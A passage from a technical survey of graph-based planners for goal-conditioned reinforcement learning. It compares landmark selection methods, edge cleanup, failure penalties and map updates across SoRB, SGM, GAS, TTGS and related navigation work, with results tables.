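A planner can also spread its nodes out without testing whether they are interchangeable. *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching* (Huang, Liu and Su, 2019) does this with farthest-point sampling. The agent draws a large random set of states from the replay buffer, picks one as a landmark, and repeatedly adds the state farthest from all the landmarks chosen so far. It can use straight-line distance or a distance from the critic. As in SoRB, the planner links landmarks only if their learned distance is below a cap.

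Huang and colleagues compared farthest-point sampling with uniform sampling in a U-shaped maze, where a simulated ant always started at the same position and had to reach the other side. Farthest-point sampling had a much higher success rate, which they attribute to exploration. The farthest states tend to lie at the edge of the area the agent has visited, so its landmarks spread towards the goal as training went on. An agent that plans from a fixed set of recordings does not get this benefit.

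The method protects rare places, such as a doorway with only five images, if they are far from other landmarks. But with critic distances, it has the same weakness as two-way merging when places look alike. If two rooms look alike, the learned distances between them are short, so once one room has landmarks, the planner may choose none in the other.

### Clusters in GAS

*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) combines merging with a learned distance. Its planner, GAS, maps each state to a point in a 32-dimensional space, trained so that the straight-line distance between two points matches the number of steps between the states. This distance obeys the triangle inequality but is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a trip that is easy one way and impossible the other, like the bottle's fall.

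GAS first filters the recordings. For each state, it compares the direction the agent moved over the next H steps with the direction to the first later state at a learned distance of at least H. If the two directions agree closely, the agent was moving efficiently, and GAS keeps the state. The filter keeps 2% to 8% of the states in the four datasets Baek and colleagues tested it on.

It then goes through the remaining states once. A state joins the nearest cluster if it is within a set radius of its centre, and otherwise starts a new cluster. At the end, GAS moves each centre to the average of its members and links centres at most H apart. The paper's text gives the cluster radius as H, while its pseudocode gives H/2. H/2 makes more sense, because with a radius of H, every new centre would start more than H from all the others, and the graph would have hardly any edges.

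Checking a single distance is enough here because, by the triangle inequality, any state within distance r of a centre passes the two-way test with threshold r, provided the centre has not yet moved. But Theorem 1 is still of little use with the cap, since H − 2(H/2) is again zero.

In the giant ant maze with "stitch" data, GAS reached 88% of its goals with 1,966 nodes, while HIQL without a graph reached 1%. When Baek and colleagues skipped the filter, the graph grew to 3,490 nodes and success fell to 75%. The filter changes which states the graph contains as well as how many, so the drop in success is not evidence that a smaller graph is better in itself.

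They also varied H:

| H | Giant ant, stitch: nodes | Success | Large ant, explore: nodes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12,901 | 80.7% | 15,143 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 1,966 | 88.3% | 2,499 | 94.2% |
| 12 | 688 | 80.2% | 1,126 | 87.6% |
| 16 | 375 | 68.5% | 679 | 90.2% |

The best graph was fairly small in the first maze and the largest of the four in the second. H also sets the maximum edge length and how far away the policy's training subgoals are, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of nodes.

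With the same number of nodes, GAS's clustering did better than farthest-point sampling and k-means++, a standard clustering method, on every task tested. Baek and colleagues attribute this to the even spacing of the nodes, which keeps the graph connected. They did not compare their clusters with a random sample of states.

### Random samples that work as well

Opryshko and colleagues compared clustering with random sampling and found that clustering brought TTGS no significant gain. They drew 80,000 states at random and clustered them in one pass, with a radius of half the penalty threshold and up to 4,000 centres. In all seven mazes, the success rate with HIQL was within 2 percentage points of the rate for 4,000 random states. In the giant ant maze with "stitch" data, it was 69% with clustering and 70% without. Clustering took between 11 and 32 minutes, while building the graph from a random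 sample took about 40 seconds.

This did not test two-way consistency, because the clustering rule checks only the learned distance from a state to a centre, not the distance back. In five of the seven mazes, the clustering also reached its limit of 4,000 centres, so it may not have covered the remaining states. In the giant point maze with "navigate" data, it stopped well below the limit, and its 613 nodes did as well as 4,000 random ones (74% against 73%). Clustering could therefore still help a planner with limited memory.

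Random sampling might do better in OGBench than in ViZDoom for a few reasons. A sample of 4,000 states probably includes several from every doorway. TTGS also uses no cleanup, so having fewer edges to repair wouldn't help it, and its penalty on long edges already discourages many bad paths. Success in the giant ant maze rose from 29% with 125 random nodes to 81% with 8,000.

Opryshko and colleagues also compared TTGS directly with GAS, without tuning either planner for each maze. They took the settings for both from the ant mazes and used them for the point and the humanoid as well:

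| Maze and data | HIQL | HIQL with TTGS | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant point, navigate | 47% | 68% | 5% |
| Giant point, stitch | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Giant ant, navigate | 67% | 68% | 76% |
| Giant ant, stitch | 2% | 48% | 86% |
| Large ant, explore | 5% | 60% | 91% |
| Giant humanoid, navigate | 14% | 78% | 14% |
| Giant humanoid, stitch | 4% | 69% | 8% |

GAS did better in all three ant mazes, for which its settings were chosen, and TTGS did much better everywhere else. The two planners differ in their distances, policies and edge rules as well as their nodes, so the table can't show which way of choosing nodes is better. With settings tuned for the humanoid, GAS reached 86% and 82% in the two giant humanoid mazes, slightly above HIQL with TTGS at 85% and 78%. Its low humanoid scores in the table are therefore due to settings that don't transfer from the ant to the humanoid.

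## Testing edges in the environment and deleting those that fail

Merging and edge limits can't remove a false edge that looks exactly like a good one. An agent that can act in the environment can try the edge and see whether it arrives. This takes time, and the agent has to fail a trip to find each false edge.

### The cleanup procedure

In SGM, Emmons and colleagues call this step cleanup. The agent repeats the following:

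1. Pick a random goal and find the shortest path to it in the graph.
2. Head for the next waypoint on the path.
3. If the agent arrives within a fixed number of steps, continue to the waypoint after it.
4. If it doesn't, delete the edge it was trying to cross and plan a new path.

The step limit was 30 in PointEnv, 10 in ViZDoom and 9 in SafetyGym. The PointEnv limit is three times the longest edge the length cap allows, which leaves room for a slow crossing.

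The SGM paper illustrates cleanup with a run in SafetyGym. The agent follows its waypoints until it meets a wall that its plan passes through. It deletes the edge across the wall, plans again and reaches the goal by a clear route. This was a test run, so the agent can repair its graph during a task as well as beforehand.

Shortest paths tend to use false short edges, which helps here because the agent tests those edges as it travels. In the corridor example, the false edge from place 2 to place 11 lies on the planned path for 19 of the 132 ordered pairs of places. A random trip therefore has a 14% chance of testing it, and 20 random trips have a 96% chance of testing it at least once. Cleanup may never find a false edge that no shortest path uses, but such an edge does no harm.

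Cleanup deletes edges but does not correct their lengths. If the policy can find its own way from place 2 to place 11, it arrives after 27 steps. This is within PointEnv's limit of 30, so the edge stays in the graph with a length of 3 steps. For a trip from place 5 to place 12, the planner still sends the agent back to place 2 and on to place 11, which takes 39 steps instead of 21.

The test also depends on the agent recognising that it has arrived. In ViZDoom, the agent uses the learned distance to compare images and work out where it is. If it stands at one of two identical walls, it could conclude that it has already reached the other, and the false edge between them would pass. Emmons and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

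### Results from 2020

In the thin-walled PointEnv maze, SoRB reached only 28% of its goals with its own graph after 400,000 cleanup steps. Emmons and colleagues found that it reached 100% with the graph merged by SGM after the same amount of cleanup.

In ViZDoom, SGM reached 55.3% of its goals after 54,000 cleanup steps and 60.7% after 114,000, against 39.3% for SPTM with a random sample of images. SPTM's graph had no cleanup, and the paper gives no figure for SGM before cleanup, so the gain combines the effects of merging and cleanup. (In SafetyGym, where the paper does report both, cleanup raised SGM's success from 38% to 93%.)

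The extra cleanup in ViZDoom left success on the hardest goals at 26%, compared with 12% for an agent moving at random. If these failures come from perceptual aliasing, as Emmons and colleagues think, more cleanup of the same kind might not help, because the agent can also mistake one place for another when it checks its position.

### Why the dense graph hardly improves

In a dense graph, deleting one false edge leaves another nearly parallel to it. In the earlier example with 20 remembered states on each side of a wall, the full graph contains 400 false edges through the same stretch of wall. When the agent deletes one, the shortest path switches to another edge of almost the same length, and the agent fails again.

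For SoRB's graph in PointEnv, Emmons and colleagues allowed 18 steps per attempt. Removing all 400 edges would take 7,200 steps at the wall, not counting the trips there. After merging, one 30-step attempt would be enough.

The paper's plots of success during cleanup fit this explanation. SGM improved quickly, the dense SPTM graph in SafetyGym improved slowly, and SoRB's graph in PointEnv hardly improved. Emmons and colleagues conclude that the dense graphs contain too many errors to correct quickly.

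The number of errors may not fully explain the PointEnv result, though, because Emmons and colleagues also limited SoRB's graph to five successors per node. They don't say how many nodes it had, but if it had 1,000, as in most of the original SoRB experiments, it had at most 5,000 edges, and 400,000 steps would allow at least 80 steps per edge.

Another possible cause is that cleanup only deletes edges between remembered states. In Eysenbach and colleagues' SoRB, the planner also adds the agent's current state to the graph, with new edges from the critic. Next to a thin wall, the critic could keep adding false edges to the other side, no matter how many old ones the agent had deleted. No experiment has tested this explanation.

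Baranski and Tani (2024), in *Life, uh, Finds a Way*, propose a rule that would help with parallel edges. When part of a plan fails, their agent avoids similar parts of other plans until it has no other options left. At the wall in this example, one failure could rule out all 400 false edges. If there were a door a little further along, the agent might overlook it at first but would eventually try there. They tested this only in simulation, with an agent that knows its exact state, so it may not work as well with images.

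### Deleting good edges by mistake

A policy sometimes fails on an edge that it can normally cross. If it crosses a true edge 95% of the time and a plan has 20 edges, the probability that the agent wrongly deletes at least one of them while following the whole plan is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

This assumes that failures are independent and that the agent continues along the plan after each one. If the agent deletes an edge only after failing twice in a row, the probability falls to

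$$1 - (1 - 0.05^2)^{20} \approx 0.05$$

The price is a second attempt at every false edge, which in PointEnv means 60 steps at the wall instead of 30.

Even the stricter rule eventually deletes good edges if cleanup goes on for long enough. With a failure rate p of 5%, an edge lasts for an average of 1/p = 20 attempts if one failure is enough to delete it. If deletion takes two consecutive failures, the average is

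$$\frac{1 + p}{p^2} = 420$$

attempts. In SafetyGym, a million steps of cleanup at no more than 9 steps per attempt means over 110,000 attempts. With a 5% failure rate, SGM's one-failure rule could have deleted thousands of good edges. Since SGM still reached 93% of its goals, the policy probably crossed good edges much more reliably than that, or else the graph had many alternative routes.

Repeated attempts help less if the policy always gets stuck at the same corner. Deleting the edge around that corner makes sense for the current policy, which can't follow it. But if the policy later learns to get round the corner, the graph will lack a useful edge.

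### Restoring edges

*Successor Feature Landmarks for Long-Horizon Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Hoang, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) uses SGM's cleanup but discards any failure more than 80,000 steps old. The agent is still learning while it builds its graph, so an early failure may only mean that the policy had not yet learned to cross that edge. However, false edges also return, and the agent has to fail on them again before they are removed.

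Hoang and colleagues' planner, SFL, draws an edge between two remembered states only if the agent has already moved between them often enough. In ViZDoom, the graph still contained many false edges because the agent sometimes confused its position with a distant place that looked similar. In one maze, cleanup and a second filter reduced the number of edges in a graph of 517 remembered states from 8,316 to 2,984. The second filter keeps only edges between states that the agent added to its memory at similar times. When drawn on a map, the remaining edges matched the maze's walls much better. Hoang and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two filters or test whether forgetting helped.

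Under SGM's rule, a deleted edge stays deleted, but in a changing environment it can become usable again when an obstacle disappears. Lifelong maps for robots have to allow for this. In simulations for *OpenNavMap* (2026), a mapping system for visual navigation, an obstacle blocked a corridor during a robot's first two sessions. The system restored the blocked edges once they again met its conditions for a passable route, and the robot could plan through the corridor from the third session on.

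### Raising the cost instead of deleting

A planner can also keep a failed edge but make it more expensive. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, multiply the length of an edge from $v_1$ to $v_2$ by a factor that depends on past failures:

$$\tilde d(v_1, v_2) = d(v_1, v_2) \times \max\left(1,\ c\,f(v_2)\right)$$

Here f is the share of attempts that failed in the area around $v_2$, and c sets the strength of the penalty. In the paper's tests, c = 5 worked best. With that value, the length starts to rise when more than 20% of attempts fail, and it can grow to at most five times its original value. The penalty starts only after a set number of successful visits, so that failures by an untrained policy don't distort the graph.

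In a maze with a narrow passage, the penalty steered a simulated ant away from walls where it often got stuck. The ant still used the passage when there was no other route, whereas deleting that edge would have left no path between the two parts of the maze. Removing the penalty also made learning worse in a task where the ant had to collect two keys.

The same penalty would not fix the corridor. Even if every attempt to reach place 11 failed, the false edge would grow only from 3 steps to 15. The planned route from 1 to 12 would then be 21 steps, still shorter than the correct 33-step route, so the agent would keep walking into the wall. The correct route would also become longer, because the penalty applies to all edges into the area around place 11, including the good one from place 10. Penalties of this size suit risky edges, but a false edge through a wall needs a much larger penalty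 or deletion.

Another way to weight an edge is to estimate the probability P that the robot can cross it. *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (2024), which describes a system for teams of robots, uses −log P as the weight. Adding these weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the one the robot is most likely to complete, assuming that the edges succeed or fail independently. For example, a path of 20 edges with a 95% chance each has a total weight of 1.03, while a single edge with a 30% chance has a weight of 1.20, so the planner takes the 20 edges. When a robot's own experience contradicts the estimate from the map, the robot uses its experience. But it can't mark an edge as impassable based on another robot's data.

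This cost ignores travel time. In *The STRANDS Project* (2016), robots that ran for long periods in everyday buildings recorded whether they crossed each edge and how long it took, then chose routes that were quick and likely to succeed. Robots were therefore already learning from failed edges before SoRB, and in 2020 SGM applied the idea to graphs whose edges come from a learned distance.

Chen proposes a procedure that adjusts the whole graph instead of individual edges. If the agent fails to follow its path in more than 5% of test runs, the procedure lowers the maximum edge length. If more than 5% of runs have no path, it adds waypoints and allows longer edges. Like any length cap, it can't single out a false short edge.

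### A robot that updates its map

*Lifelong Topological Visual Navigation* (Wiyatno, Xu and Paull, 2021) describes a real robot that updates edge weights, deletes edges and adds nodes to its graph. A network takes two images with depth information and predicts the probability that the robot can get from one to the other, as well as the distance between them. Each edge starts with this probability, and the robot updates it with Bayes' rule after every attempt. The robot deletes an edge only if an attempt fails and the probability has dropped below a threshold.

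The more confident the network initially is in a false edge, the more failures the robot needs before deleting it. Suppose the robot fails on 5% of its attempts at true edges and always fails on false ones, and it deletes an edge when the probability that the edge is true falls below 10%. If that probability starts at 60%, it drops to 7% after one failure, and the robot deletes the edge. If it starts at 99%, it drops to 83%, then 20%, then 1%, so the robot deletes the edge only after the third failure.

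After a successful trip, the robot also updates the length of the edge, but it uses another prediction from the network instead of the distance it travelled, so a consistent error in the predicted lengths can remain. The network's output also determines whether the robot counts as having arrived, so the method can make the same mistake as SGM when two places look alike.

If the graph has no path to a goal, the robot adds stored images until it finds one, and keeps only the new images on that path. This can repair a gap left by wrongly deleting an edge, but it can also introduce new false edges. In simulated homes, Wiyatno and colleagues found that success generally rose as the robot made more trips, with occasional drops that they attribute to edges from newly added images.

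In real-world tests, the robot attempted 20 trips in a studio apartment and 20 in a university laboratory, before and after it had updated its map during 30 other trips. The number of successful trips rose from 4 to 13 in the apartment and from 4 to 14 in the laboratory. These are large gains for so little experience, but the tests were small and don't separate the effect of deleting edges from that of adding nodes.

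### When testing is too costly or unsafe

SGM needed far more experience than that robot. At one step per second, its 400,000 cleanup steps in PointEnv would take more than four and a half days of continuous driving, and its million steps in SafetyGym would take almost twelve. That is practical in a simulator, but a physical robot wears out and needs supervision.

The agent finds false edges by failing to cross them, and some failures do damage. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation ignores any damage on the way to the goal. Cleanup therefore counts one failed edge whether the robot stops gently at a wall or falls down a staircase. A failure can also be irreversible. If an edge requires the agent to save a falling bottle, one failed test breaks the bottle.

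*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Parimi and Williams, 2025) tries to remove dangerous edges before the agent uses them. It adds to SoRB a second critic that predicts how much danger the agent will meet along each edge, and drops any edge whose predicted danger is above a limit. It also trains the policy to avoid danger. On hard trips in a two-dimensional maze, the danger a single agent accumulated averaged 3.09 with this method and 4.05 with SoRB, though it varied a lot between trips. The agent always reached the goal with both methods.

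On easy trips, SoRB's average cost was 1.38, while the same policy without a graph averaged 0.46. Shortest-path planning can therefore lead an agent into danger it would otherwise have avoided. The second critic reduces this risk, but it is also learned and can underestimate danger. It needs harmful experiences during training, which means using a simulator or accepting the damage.

With a fixed dataset, the agent can't test edges before deployment. Bae and colleagues propose looking for failures in the recordings instead. Their method gives each edge a penalty, which is the average of how much further from the goal the agent would be than at the edge's starting point, taken over all the places that recorded trips reached after the edge's end point. Places closer to the goal than the starting point count as zero. Suppose the agent is 50 steps from the goal and considers entering a black hole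 in the teleport maze, with exits 10, 200 and 200 steps from the goal. The penalty is then (0 + 150 + 150)/3 = 100. If one exit has no path to the goal, the penalty is infinite and the planner drops the edge.

This works for failures that the recordings contain. They usually don't show a false edge through a wall failing, because no recorded trip attempts it. The method also measures distance to the goal by adding up a critic's predictions between landmarks, so one falsely short edge can make a bad place look close to the goal.

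An agent trained on fixed data can still learn from failures once it is in use. Opryshko and colleagues point out that the graph in TTGS doesn't depend on the goal, so an agent can reuse it for later tasks. If the agent deleted an edge after failing to cross it, all later plans would avoid that edge. They did not test this. The first failure would still happen during a real task, which is acceptable for a simulated ant but may not be for a robot near a staircase.
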